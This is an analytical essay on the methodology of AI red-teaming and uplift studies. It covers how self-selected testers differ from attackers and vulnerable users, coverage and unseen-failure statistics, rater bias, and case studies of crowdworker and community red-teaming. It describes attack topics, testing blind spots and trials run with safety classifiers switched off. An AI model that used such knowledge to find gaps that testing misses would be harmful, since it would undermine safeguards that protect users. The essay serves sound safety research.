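Neither set of volunteers got the most out of the models. In the computer study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. In the laboratory study, 40% of the people given models never uploaded an image, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues think more proficient novices might have done better. An attacker who had spent a year learning to use AI could therefore gain more than these results suggest. The models also dated from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

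Smaller trials have influenced decisions about safeguards. According to Zhang, Knight and colleagues, Anthropic's own novice trials on Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons. The results contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The same researchers say that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants. In a group of five, one unusually capable person's score counts for a fifth of the average, so a small trial can mislead even with random assignment. The best-known early studies, by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND in 2024, tested planning and finding information rather than laboratory work.

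### How close are the recruits to an attacker?

A developer's threat model describes who might misuse a system and how. For biological weapons, it may include someone who wants to cause mass harm, keeps trying for a long time and perhaps has little training. The volunteers in these studies match parts of this description.

| Participants | Training | Amount of work | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
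| Laboratory trial (153) | At most two weeks of relevant laboratory work | 39 sessions of four hours | Equipped laboratory, no outside help |
| Written questions (10) | Backgrounds outside science | Many questions over two months | Computer, with and without models |
| Coding problems (47) | Technical or scientific background, could program | Usually one problem each | Computer, with or without models |

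Training is the easiest attacker trait to match. The ten people who answered written questions are good stand-ins for an attacker who knows little science. The laboratory volunteers match that attacker less well, because most were undergraduates and half came from biological sciences, but they might resemble a disaffected biology student quite well.

The volunteers match attackers less closely on persistence. A volunteer who attended every session of the laboratory trial worked for 156 hours, which is long for a study but far less than someone who devotes years to an attack would work. Hong and colleagues also barred participants from studying at home or asking anyone for help, whereas an attacker could do both and could recruit accomplices.

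In other ways, the volunteers' task was easier than an attacker's. Hong and colleagues provided a laboratory and an inventory of materials, which an attacker would have to acquire without arousing suspicion. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. The volunteers also had no reason to hide what they were doing. These advantages raise the estimated success rate, while the ways in which their task was harder lower it, and the trial can't show which effect is larger.

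They affect the uplift less predictably. A model might help more if an attacker is working alone at home with nobody to ask, or less if the main obstacle is buying equipment. Hong and colleagues tested whether the models' effect on cell culture depended on reasoning ability, experience of biology or experience with AI, and found no clear sign that it did. If that held generally, it would be easier to apply the result to other people. But they could check this for only one task, and their sample was mostly undergraduates, so it didn't include much variety.

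Participants in these studies don't intend to cause harm. Amazon's study came closest to including intent by giving each participant a fictional attacker to play, but people who agree to play a terrorist aren't necessarily like terrorists. Students pretending to apply for Carnahan and McFarland's prison study didn't show the traits that set the real applicants apart. Answering a questionnaire is very different from planning an attack, but the result is a reason to doubt that people playing a role resemble the people they imitate.

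Studies that resemble the threat more closely may also have more self-selection. Most people could grow cells in a laboratory without moral discomfort, but some would refuse to write a plan for killing people. Those who agree to write one may be more unusual in what they are willing to do.

### The case for supervised volunteers

One reply is that researchers can't ethically recruit people with malicious intent. A researcher who advertised for people planning mass murder would have a duty to report anyone who answered, and teaching them laboratory skills would create the danger the study was meant to measure. On this view, volunteers who work under supervision with harmless materials are the best available stand-in for an attacker.

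This argument is convincing about intent, but it doesn't justify the other gaps. Researchers could recruit more people who never went to university, or pay participants to continue for a year. They could also allow study at home and teach people to use the models well. Hong and colleagues suggest longer studies and more training with AI. These changes would cost more, and a developer might replace the model before a year-long study ended.

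How much participants' lack of malicious intent matters depends on how malice affects what people do. If it mainly makes them keep trying, researchers can partly imitate it with time and money, as Hong and colleagues did with their completion bonus. If it also makes people reckless, payment won't reproduce that effect. Hong and colleagues had to exclude anyone who refused to follow the laboratory's safety rules. A real attacker might ignore such rules, which could save weeks or make the attacker the first person to fall ill.

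## When does a skewed tester pool give a wrong answer?

A sample is biased only relative to a target population, the people it is meant to represent. Testers who find violent text easy to read may suit a test of what an attacker could do with a chatbot, but not a test of whether its answers would disturb a typical user. Meng (2018) makes this point about data in general in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, noting that the same dataset can be excellent for one purpose and "useless for another". Tests of extreme content have at least three possible target populations: attackers in tests for misuse, ordinary and vulnerable users in tests for accidental harm, and usually the public when people rate how bad an output is.

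### Attackers, users and the public

Attackers are the hardest of these to sample. According to a textbook passage quoted in *How to Assess the External Validity and Model Validity of Therapeutic Trials*, random sampling requires "a well bounded population from which to sample". There is no list of people who will try to misuse a chatbot, like the voter lists that pollsters can sample from. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they have to assume which of a terrorist's characteristics matter most and look for those in their participants. Any claim that a pool of testers represents attackers depends on such assumptions.

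Users who come to harm by accident can be found, but they behave quite differently from attackers. Someone who is suicidal or delusional may get a dangerous answer without trying to defeat any safeguard. Testing only with attackers could mislead a developer about these users. The attackers' success rate would overstate how often users encounter the failures found in testing, because most users aren't looking for them. Attackers could also miss failures that arise only in long, sincere conversations, which they have no reason to start.

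Even a representative sample of users might contain too few vulnerable ones. If one user in a hundred were in crisis, a random sample of 200 would include about two. Screening makes this worse. The South Korean researchers who turned away seven applicants with symptoms of trauma were protecting them, but a chatbot company that did the same would lose the testers who most resembled its vulnerable users. A calm professional can pretend to be in distress, but the conversation will then depend on how the professional imagines distress.

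The public is the natural target for judgements of severity, though not always the right one. The law determines whether an image is illegal, and chemists are the ones to judge whether a plan for a chemical attack would work. If a chatbot insults a small minority, the public's average reaction could hide how badly members of that minority take it. Choosing the target here means deciding whose reaction counts, which statistics can't settle. The researchers whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed said that harmfulness depends on law, language and culture, yet none of the 22 reported working with anyone outside computer science on red teaming.

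### Attackers choose themselves too

Bold and transgressive volunteers may resemble attackers much more closely than a random sample of the public would. Attackers are willing to do something that most people find repellent, and opting in to violent content takes a milder form of the same willingness. A random sample would consist almost entirely of people who would never attack anything. If, to invent a number, one adult in 10,000 would ever seriously seek a model's help with violence, a random sample of 500 adults would have only about a 5% chance of including even one such person.

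Some evidence from other fields supports this defence of self-selection. The men who applied to Carnahan and McFarland's prison study were more aggressive and manipulative than other applicants, so an invitation that sounds transgressive can attract somewhat more transgressive people. Computer security already relies on similar reasoning. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes the fashion for hiring "ethical hackers" on the grounds that they think like potential attackers. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025) studied how attackers behave using records of skilled red teamers, who attacked a simulated company network in groups of 19 or 20 over two eight-hour days.

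This is a good argument against the view that testers should always resemble the general public, but a much weaker argument that volunteers resemble attackers.

Volunteers may be unusual in ways that make them less like attackers. People who offered to be infected with COVID-19 were socially bolder than other people but more cautious about unethical behaviour. Organisers can make the pool even more ethically cautious, as Anthropic did when it graded applicants partly on ethics. A former nurse might accept gory projects because blood doesn't bother her, but that tolerance would be all she shared with an attacker. The GAMBiT researchers gave their red teamers psychological questionnaires, which shows that measuring such people is feasible. But hackers who let researchers log every keystroke are very different from criminals, and a questionnaire can't measure how different without criminals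 to compare them with.

Even volunteers who resemble attackers in temperament may try different methods. Many hobbyists enjoy the puzzle of getting round a safeguard, while a criminal wants the result and will use whatever works. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* notes that real-world attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. A pool of enthusiasts could therefore report an ingenious attack and overlook a crude one that also works.

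Attackers also differ from each other. A fraudster, a terrorist and a teenager who wants a sexual image of a classmate have little in common except that they all need to get past a model's safeguards, so a developer may learn nothing about two of them from testers who resemble the third.

Researchers in older fields also haven't settled how well stand-ins work. Software protection makes programs hard to copy, analyse or tamper with, and researchers test it by asking people to break it. *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (2023) found only three experiments with professional experts in the field, and only five papers with experiments lasting at least a working day. According to the survey, it is an open question whether short experiments with non-experts reveal anything about real attacks.

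Testers who are looking for failures don't need to resemble attackers. For each failure an attacker might find, the pool needs enough people with a decent chance of finding it, and it does no harm if they find other things too.

### The chance of finding a failure

Probability theory gives a simple formula for this. Suppose there are several types of tester. Type k makes up a share wₖ of the people from whom the organiser draws testers, and each tester of that type has a probability pₖ of finding a particular failure. A tester drawn at random then finds the failure with probability Σ wₖpₖ, which is the average of the pₖ weighted by how common each type is. The same tester misses it with probability 1 − Σ wₖpₖ. If n testers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is that number multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one finds it, which is the pool's coverage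 of the failure, is therefore:

coverage = 1 − (1 − Σ wₖpₖ)ⁿ

A hypothetical pool contains two types of tester. Each type A tester has a 0.002 chance of finding a certain failure, and each type B tester has a 0.10 chance. If the pool has equal numbers of each, the average chance is 0.051, and at least one of 100 testers finds the failure 99.5% of the time. If the pool is 98% type A and 2% type B, the average chance falls to 0.00396, and at least one of 100 testers finds the failure only about 33% of the time.

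| Share of type B | Chance that 100 testers find the failure | Testers needed to match the even pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 18% | 2,615 |
| 2% | 33% | 1,320 |
| 10% | 69% | 441 |
| 20% | 89% | 240 |
| 50% | 99.5% | 100 |

The pool with 2% type B needs about 13 times as many testers to do as well as the even pool. Doubling its size with people from the same source would still give only about a 55% chance of finding the failure. Raising the share of type B from 2% to 10% would raise that chance more, with no extra testers.

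A clean result from a skewed pool is weaker evidence that the failure doesn't exist. Suppose the developer initially thought there was a 50% chance that it existed. If 100 testers from the even pool find nothing, the developer can lower that probability to about 0.5%, but if the testers come from the skewed pool, it should fall only to about 40%. Both results would appear in a report as "100 testers found no failures of this kind".

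A skewed pool does little harm when the most common type of tester is reasonably good at finding the failure. If type A's chance were 0.05 instead of 0.002, the pool with 98% type A would find the failure 99.5% of the time, the same rate as the even pool in the original example. So self-selection probably matters less for failures that almost any tester would come across than for failures that only a few people would think to look for.

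The even pool can do better overall even when type B is not the better type overall. Suppose there is a second failure for which the two types swap their chances. The skewed pool is almost certain to find it, and the even pool finds it 99.5% of the time. Moving from the skewed pool to the even one therefore lowers the chance of finding the second failure by about half a percentage point and raises the chance of finding the first by 67 points. The loss is small because once a pool has plenty of people who are good at finding a failure, another one adds very little.

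A tester's chance of finding a failure is the chance of provoking it multiplied by the chance of then recognising it. Type A might provoke this failure 2% of the time and recognise it 10% of the time, while type B provokes it 20% of the time and recognises it 50% of the time. These invented figures give the same overall chances of 0.002 and 0.10. If people who recognise the failure as often as type B checked every transcript, type A's chance would rise fivefold and the skewed pool's coverage would go from 33% to 69%, because many of the missed failures were already in the transcripts.

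The formula assumes that testers work independently. If they swap tips, or all learned from the same online forum, a hundred of them may explore little more than twenty would. The formula also treats each tester as having a single chance, but in practice one person makes many attempts. Further attempts by the same person seem to find less than attempts by someone new. Maillart and colleagues studied 35 programmes in which companies paid outsiders for reporting software bugs, and found that each person could expect to find only a limited number of bugs in any one programme. This fits an earlier theory that everyone brings a slightly different set of skills and mindset.

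That finding has other possible explanations, since people also left for newer programmes where bugs were easier to find. Maillart and colleagues report that the number of bugs grew more than in proportion to the number of people taking part. For a fixed set of bugs, the coverage formula predicts less than proportional growth, because later testers often rediscover what earlier ones found. Perhaps the larger programmes had more bugs to find. The study supports recruiting new people, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from their being different.

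The largest gap is in the inputs to the coverage calculation. An organiser needs to know how likely each type of tester is to find a failure, and the types that matter for extreme content may not be obvious ones such as men and women or engineers and nurses.

### Estimating what remains unseen

Researchers can estimate how much a test has missed, without knowing anyone's chances of finding a failure, by using the Good-Turing estimator from a 1953 paper by I. J. Good. Ecologists use it to estimate what share of the animals in an area belong to species they haven't yet seen. They divide the number of species seen exactly once by the total number of animals seen. For AI testing, the species are kinds of failure and the animals are attempts.

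This works because each recorded attempt can be treated as if it were the next one. It would have been a surprise if it produced a kind of failure that no other attempt did. The share of such attempts is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once divided by the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent and come from the same source, the next one should produce a new kind of failure with about that probability.

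*STADS* (2018) applied the idea to a fuzzer, a program that looks for bugs by feeding software randomly altered inputs. After twelve hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths through the software had come up exactly once, so the chance that the next input would follow a new path was about seven in a million. Twelve hours later, the chance was below one in a million. These estimates are much more informative than knowing only that the fuzzer had found no crashes.

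Human testers produce far fewer attempts, and the mathematical guarantee of an estimate's accuracy is loose for small samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a version of this guarantee. With 1,000 independent attempts, it gives 95% confidence that the estimate is within about 16 percentage points of the truth, and with 10,000, within about 5. The estimate will often be closer than that, but a developer worried about a failure that affects one conversation in a thousand can't rely on the guarantee.

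The estimate also applies only to the source of the attempts, and more data doesn't change that. A footnote in *STADS* limits its statistical claims to inputs the fuzzer can generate. If a bug needs an input the fuzzer can't generate, running the fuzzer for another year won't raise the estimate of what it has missed.

A pool of testers has the same limitation. Suppose that testers who are at ease with disturbing material make 5,000 attempts and see five kinds of failure exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that their next attempt will reveal a new kind of failure is 5 ÷ 5,000, or 0.1%. Now suppose that 10% of the product's conversations are with people in distress, and that one in fifty of these leads to a failure that never occurs with the testers. That failure would affect 0.2% of all conversations, twice the estimate, even without counting anything else the testers had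 missed. These numbers are invented, but in general, as the same people keep testing, their estimate falls towards zero while the rate of failures that only other users encounter stays the same.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed a related method that lets a developer check the estimate repeatedly and stop testing once it is low enough. They tried it on records of AI agents writing software, which contained 538 kinds of failure. When all the labels were correct and the test sessions came from the target population, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the next session had less than a 10% chance of revealing a new kind of failure.

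They acknowledge that people who try a product before release may use it for different tasks than the public does. Their method can correct for this if the developer knows how much more common each task is among users than among testers, and if that ratio has an upper limit. For example, if users raise suicide in one conversation in a hundred and testers in one in a thousand, each tester conversation about suicide counts ten times. The method can't correct for the difference if every tester has declined the topic, because there are no conversations to count. Even the correct ratio doesn't account for any difference between how testers and suicidal people talk about suicide.

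A tester who doesn't recognise a failure also won't record it, so the estimate of what remains unseen goes down when it shouldn't. Li and colleagues consider a similar problem with AI models that label failures. Their guarantee requires that every true failure has some chance of being checked correctly, because otherwise the labeller could miss a whole category for ever. A pool of testers who have all grown used to cruelty might fail to meet that condition for cruel outputs.

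The estimate also assumes that the source of attempts stays the same, but testers change their approach as they learn. *STADS* reports a related forecast that was wrong for a similar reason. Ten minutes into a run, the forecast was that the fuzzer would have exercised 71.7% of the software's code after another five minutes. The true figure was 83.3%, because the fuzzer changes its behaviour in response to what it finds. Similarly, red teamers who discover a new technique could make a reassuring estimate out of date in an afternoon.

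### When testers' ratings replace the public's

For ratings, what matters is how far the pool's average lies from the average of the target population. Meng showed that this error is always the product of three numbers:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population who join, and σ is the standard deviation of everyone's answers, which measures how much people disagree. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between joining and the answer a person gives or would give. It is negative if people who would give higher ratings are less likely to join.

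The identity follows from the definitions. If each person gets a 1 for joining and a 0 for staying out, the average answer among those who joined, minus the average for everyone, equals the covariance between joining and the answers, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the ones and zeros is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f leaves √((1 − f)/f). None of this depends on how people came to join, so the identity holds for volunteers as well as for a random sample.

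In another invented example, 1% of people join and the correlation is −0.05. The middle term is √99, or about 9.95, so the pool's average rating is about half a standard deviation too low.

Even a correlation of −0.05 can reflect a large difference in who joins. Suppose half the population would rate a violent output 6 out of 7 for severity, and the other half would rate it 4. The true average is 5, and the standard deviation is 1. If 0.5% of the sensitive half join and 1.5% of the tolerant half do, the overall share is 1%, the correlation is −0.05, and the pool's average is 4.5. In this example, tolerant people are only three times as likely to accept the work. That seems quite possible, since many people would refuse to read descriptions of torture for a living, but it remains a guess until someone collects the figures.

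Hiring more raters from the same source doesn't remove this error. A common measure of the damage is the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) approximates this size as f/(1 − f) divided by the square of the correlation. In the example above, this comes to about four people, so a company with 10,000 volunteers, 1% of a population of a million, would learn no more about the average rating than it would from four people chosen at random.

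Losses this large do occur in political polls. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election and saying that one would vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people would have been about as accurate as answers from 400 chosen at random. In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, Chooi (2026) found a similar problem in a 2024 survey whose organisers had matched respondents to the adult population on traits such as gender and race. For estimating Trump's share of the vote, the 4,222 respondents in Texas were as useful as 19 chosen at random, and the 85 in Vermont were as useful as 12. Some of the error came from including people who didn't vote, but a smaller correlation of −0.003 remained among those who did. Similarly, a pool of raters with the right mix of ages and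 genders could still be too tolerant.

Meng and Chooi could calculate the correlation for polls because the true election result eventually became known, but no later event reveals the true severity of a chatbot's answers. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) points out that nobody can estimate the correlation from participants alone. An organiser would need ratings from at least some of the people who declined, and they declined because they didn't want to see the material.

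The identity also assumes that taking part doesn't change people's answers. If a year of reading violent text makes raters more lenient, that exposure pushes their average further below the public's. Replacing experienced raters with new volunteers would remove this extra gap but not the one caused by self-selection.

How much the skew matters depends on how the ratings are used. Lenient raters still rank two models correctly if they underrate the harm from both by the same amount. But if a company wants to block any output that the public would rate 4.8 or higher, the output in the example would get through with its score of 4.5. The ranking could also be wrong if the raters were lenient about only one kind of content. Raters who don't mind gore but hate sexual content would make a model that produces gore look better than one that produces pornography.

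### Carrying an uplift result over to attackers

In an uplift study, unlike in red teaming, researchers can randomly choose which volunteers get a model. The groups with and without the model then contain about the same mix of people, even if the volunteers as a whole are unusual. The difference in success between the groups is therefore a fair estimate of the model's effect on these volunteers, though it may be a poor estimate of its effect on other people.

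The invented figures below are for a task that experienced people can often do unaided. The model raises their success rate by 5 percentage points and inexperienced people's by 25.

| People | Success without the model | Success with the model | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| Inexperienced | 5% | 30% | 25 points |
| Sample, 80% experienced | 49% | 58% | 9 points |
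| Target, 30% experienced | 21.5% | 40.5% | 19 points |

A study in which 80% of the volunteers were experienced would correctly report an uplift of 9 points for its sample. If only 30% of attackers were experienced, the uplift among them would be 19 points. A developer who had promised extra safeguards at 15 points would release the model without them, even though the experiment was run correctly. A sample like this could easily arise. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that organisations sometimes admit only people with security clearance, who may know far more about the subject than many attackers do.

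The error in the example requires both unequal benefits and a sample whose mix differs from the target's. If the model helped everyone by the same 9 points, the mix wouldn't affect the uplift, though the success rates would still differ. If the sample had the same mix as the target, unequal benefits would average out correctly. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* uses the term "effect modifier" for a characteristic that changes the size of an effect, as experience does here. According to the paper, an average effect always belongs to a particular population, and applying it to another requires adjusting for differences in the effect modifiers.

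The adjustment is simple arithmetic if the study reports each group separately and we know the mix among attackers, but both conditions are hard to meet. In a study of 100 people with this sample's mix, only 20 would be inexperienced, perhaps ten with the model and ten without, so one person's success would change that group's success rate by ten percentage points. The mix among attackers is a guess, and the questionnaire may not cover the characteristics that matter, since researchers are more likely to ask about biology courses than about patience or willingness to break rules. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to state which people, tasks and systems a finding should apply to, and to treat a single study as evidence about one combination of them.

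The error can also go in the other direction. In the example, inexperienced people gained more because they had more to learn. But if a model helps only people who already know enough to use its advice, a sample of experienced volunteers would overstate the uplift for beginners. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect on cell culture varied with experience, which gives little guidance about which way to adjust.

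Self-selection can distort a randomised study more directly when people stay away because of what the researchers want to measure. This happened to METR, an organisation that studies the abilities of AI systems, in an experiment unrelated to dangerous content (METR, 2026). It paid 57 software developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. By late 2025 many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and some refused to join. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided listing tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two.

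Tasks with AI took about 18% less time among developers who had also been in an earlier study and about 4% less among new recruits, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR thinks these are probably lower bounds on the speedup, because the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were missing. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour, which may have put off others. Some developers failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks, so the comparison within the sample wasn't entirely fair either.

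An uplift study of weapons could have the same problem. People who use a chatbot for everything may decline to join because they might be assigned to the group that spends weeks without one, and the results would then leave them out. Attackers can choose to use a model, and those who believe it can get them past an obstacle have more reason to begin an attack. The people who try may therefore include an unusually large share of those whom the model helps most.

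## Have blind spots been traced to who did the testing?

Researchers have found plenty of failures that one group of testers reported and another missed, but it is much harder to show that the difference came from the testers themselves. The group that missed a failure may have had narrow instructions, a short session, limited access to the model, pay that rewarded easy attacks, or a legal reason to avoid the topic. If the difference does come from who the testers were, it may reflect their language or profession, which organisers largely determine when they recruit. Self-selection is a narrower explanation, in which the people who would have found the failure had the chance to do the work and turned it down. No study comparing testers has established that this happened.

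### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic paid 324 people in the United States to attack its language models, which are now long obsolete. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes the exercise in unusual detail and was released with a dataset of 38,961 attacks.

Anthropic recruited 307 workers on Mechanical Turk and 17 on Upwork, two websites where people find freelance tasks. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, and Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. Anthropic asked them to get a chatbot to say obnoxious, offensive or harmful things. It gave them a short list of example topics but let them choose their own, and encouraged them to stay within their personal risk tolerance. It also let them decide what counted as harmful. After each message, the worker saw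 two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

Only 115 of the 324 workers answered a survey about themselves. Of those who answered, 60 were women, 54 were men, 94 were white, and none was under 25. Seventy-four had at least a college degree, about twice the national share. The 209 who didn't answer may have been different.

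About 50 people, or 15% of the workers, made about 80% of the attacks, so their habits shaped most of the dataset. Some kept reusing one sentence, changing only the group they wanted the chatbot to insult. Ganguli and colleagues blame the pay structure, since Mechanical Turk workers earn more by finishing tasks faster.

Reviewers from Upwork later read a random sample of 1,000 attacks and gave each one up to two topic labels from a list of 20. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying. Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and terrorism were among the less common.

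This is roughly the pattern one would expect if workers avoided what disturbed them, as Anthropic had told them they could. But Anthropic had also asked for offensive speech, so it isn't surprising that they produced a lot of hate speech. Getting useful help with terrorism probably takes more knowledge and patience than getting an insult, and workers paid by the conversation had a reason to choose the insult. Fear of the law may also have kept some of them away from the topic of child abuse. The study can't show how much each of these factors mattered.

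The labels may also undercount the worst material. Reviewers saw a preview of each conversation and could skip it, so they were most likely to skip the most disturbing attacks. Fifteen reviewers answered a survey about how the work made them feel, and their average score for being upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. Anthropic first sent each reviewer this survey after they had finished ten tasks, and anyone who hated the work had probably stopped by then.

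Two of the gaps in the data are hard to attribute to squeamishness, because neither involves a topic that would upset most people. The models had learned partly from computer code, but Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks that tried to misuse this coding ability. They suggest that experts might have thought of such attacks, or that the instructions could have mentioned them. Anthropic's staff also discovered, in informal testing, a successful type of attack that was missing from the crowdworkers' data. The staff presumably knew far more about the models than the crowdworkers did, and they were not paid by the conversation.

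The workers' attacks on some topics were also difficult to judge. Ganguli and colleagues didn't know whether a worker who asked about explosives or drugs could tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. Even on ordinary topics, people disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It was 0.32 when the original attacker and three reviewers used the five-point scale, and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure. Leaving out the attacker's rating raised it to 0.55. A different set of raters could therefore have produced a noticeably different list of failures.

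Ganguli and colleagues collected the attacks anonymously, so they couldn't check whether any type of person attacked differently. The survey covered traits such as age, education and disability, but not temperament. Each attack has a number identifying the worker, so someone could check whether a handful of people produced most of the attacks on rare topics. But only about 3% of the attacks have topic labels, and the worker numbers can't be used to find out what those people were like.

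The researchers checked whether a few prolific or unusually skilled workers had distorted their main results, which compared how well different safeguards resisted attack. They used a statistical model that gave each worker a separate baseline and adjusted for how harmful the worker's plan was and which website the worker came from. The main results held, which is good evidence that the comparison was sound, especially as the researchers had assigned workers to models at random. The check can't account for missing topics, because no statistical adjustment can recover attacks that nobody made.

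### Matching testers to the people under attack

A later Google DeepMind study, *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), left testers much less choice. It assigned each tester a rule to try to make the chatbot break, such as a ban on hate speech. A computer put together the rest of the instructions, including how aggressive to be and, for hate speech and stereotypes, which race, gender or combination of the two to target. Testers still chose the subject of the conversation.

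In January 2024, 313 people living in the United States spent a total of 3,236 hours on the study, about half attacking the chatbot and half rating the results, and produced 8,360 conversations. The researchers planned for half of the attacks on a particular group to come from members of that group and half from outsiders. Members usually did the rating too, but the researchers collected some ratings from outsiders for comparison. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale, and a third weighed their reasons if their ratings differed by two or more points.

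| What the researchers measured | Members of the targeted group | Outsiders | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Conversations rated as hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Conversations rated as stereotyping | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

Belonging to the targeted group made no statistically significant difference to attackers' success, but it did affect how raters judged hate speech. Raters from the group more often objected when the chatbot referred to them indirectly or used a flattering stereotype, while outsiders were more willing to excuse an answer that came with a disclaimer.

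It is unclear how large the overall difference between raters is. Members saw a broken rule in 45% of conversations about hate speech or stereotypes. For outsiders, the paper's text gives 30%, but its tables give 38% or 39%. Even those figures seem slightly low, because outsiders' separate rates for hate speech and stereotypes were both about 41%, and the combined rate should fall between them. The true difference is probably about five percentage points rather than fifteen.

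Narrow scope and unequal pay can't easily explain the results for attackers, since both groups worked on the same model under the same conditions. However, the table counts only successes, and two groups that succeed equally often can still find different failures. These failures are so common that, by the coverage formula, even ten independent attempts by either group would almost certainly produce one. A difference between the groups would matter more for rare failures, but the study wasn't designed to compare the groups on those.

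The comparison between raters is weaker because the two groups mostly read different conversations. Members alone rated 59% of the conversations, outsiders alone rated 24%, and both groups rated the remaining 17%. If the conversations that went to outsiders were milder, some of the difference between the groups would be due to the conversations rather than the raters.

Weidinger and colleagues' survey wasn't designed to study temperament, but it provides rare evidence about the mental health of AI testers. When asked about disabilities, 32.6% of the testers and raters reported anxiety and 16.3% reported depression, so the pool doesn't seem to have been limited to unusually calm people. But the study doesn't compare the participants with anyone who declined, and most of the work didn't involve extreme content.

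*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, a South Korean study of stereotypes about regional universities, can't show whether people targeted by a stereotype are better at attacking models than other people, because only targets took part. Applicants also had to describe earlier discomfort with the stereotype.

### What users complained about

Weidinger and colleagues also compared the topics of three red-teaming exercises with those of conversations in which real users had flagged a chatbot's behaviour in 2023. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source. Software sorted these by meaning into 20 groups, and reviewers labelled the groups. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts for some of these groups.

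| Topic | Anthropic, 2022 | DEF CON, 2023 | STAR, 2024 | Flagged by users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| Image analysis and software | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 13.5% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Creative writing and sexually explicit content | 16.3% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Gender and race bias | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |

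Advice and recommendations made up almost a third of users' complaints but about 1% or less of each red-teaming exercise. That gap is much larger than the one between insiders and outsiders in STAR. The testers' personalities are an unlikely cause, because hardly anyone is too squeamish to ask a chatbot for advice. Red teamers were trying to make the chatbot misbehave, while users wanted it to work. Unlike users of some products, STAR's testers also couldn't upload documents. The conversations came from different models and different years, so the table can't show how many failures each group would have found in the same chatbot.

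The table also shows that Anthropic's workers produced far more content about crime and sex than DEF CON's volunteers did, even though they were free to avoid both topics. This complicates the idea that people avoid unpleasant topics when they can. The setting may be one reason. DEF CON's volunteers typed in a conference hall, where writing a sexual story might have been embarrassing, while Anthropic's workers did the job online and probably alone.

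### Local testers and other languages

The best evidence that testers' backgrounds create blind spots comes from *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), a study of image generators conducted with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India. Over a planned 12 weeks, 524 participants, mostly students, submitted 26,139 examples of harmful images and the prompts behind them. The researchers compared these with the results of Adversarial Nibbler, an earlier contest open to anyone online, in which 104 people submitted 3,025 examples through an interface with the same design.

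The local testers reported kinds of harm that existing safety categories don't cover, such as images that broke religious norms or contained ominous symbols. Some participants in Nigeria objected to a picture of a cat's eye because people there associate cats with witchcraft. Someone in California could have seen nothing wrong with the same picture. As with STAR's raters, being an insider helped people recognise the failure.

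The local testers had other advantages. They attended workshops on AI safety and brainstormed together before they started. Supervisors gave them daily feedback, and the researchers encouraged them to draw on their own surroundings and write longer prompts. Each month the researchers also pointed out which submissions were new and which were repetitive. The universities received enough money to pay each participant an average of $120 to $150. There were five times as many local testers as there had been in the online contest, and each submitted an average of about 50 examples, compared with 29.

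The study makes a good case that local knowledge matters, because coaching someone to be creative wouldn't teach them what a cat's eye means in Kano, the Nigerian city where some of the testers studied. But the online crowd might have produced more varied attacks with the same coaching and pay, so the study can't show how much of the extra variety came from local knowledge rather than better organisation.

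It also offers little evidence about willingness. Rastogi and colleagues warned participants about distressing images and let them leave at any time. In Punjab, the researchers provided a counsellor, and about 39% of the students used the service. As in the South Korean study, finding the work difficult didn't stop everyone from doing it. To learn whether the students who stayed found different failures from those who would have refused, the researchers would have needed results from both groups.

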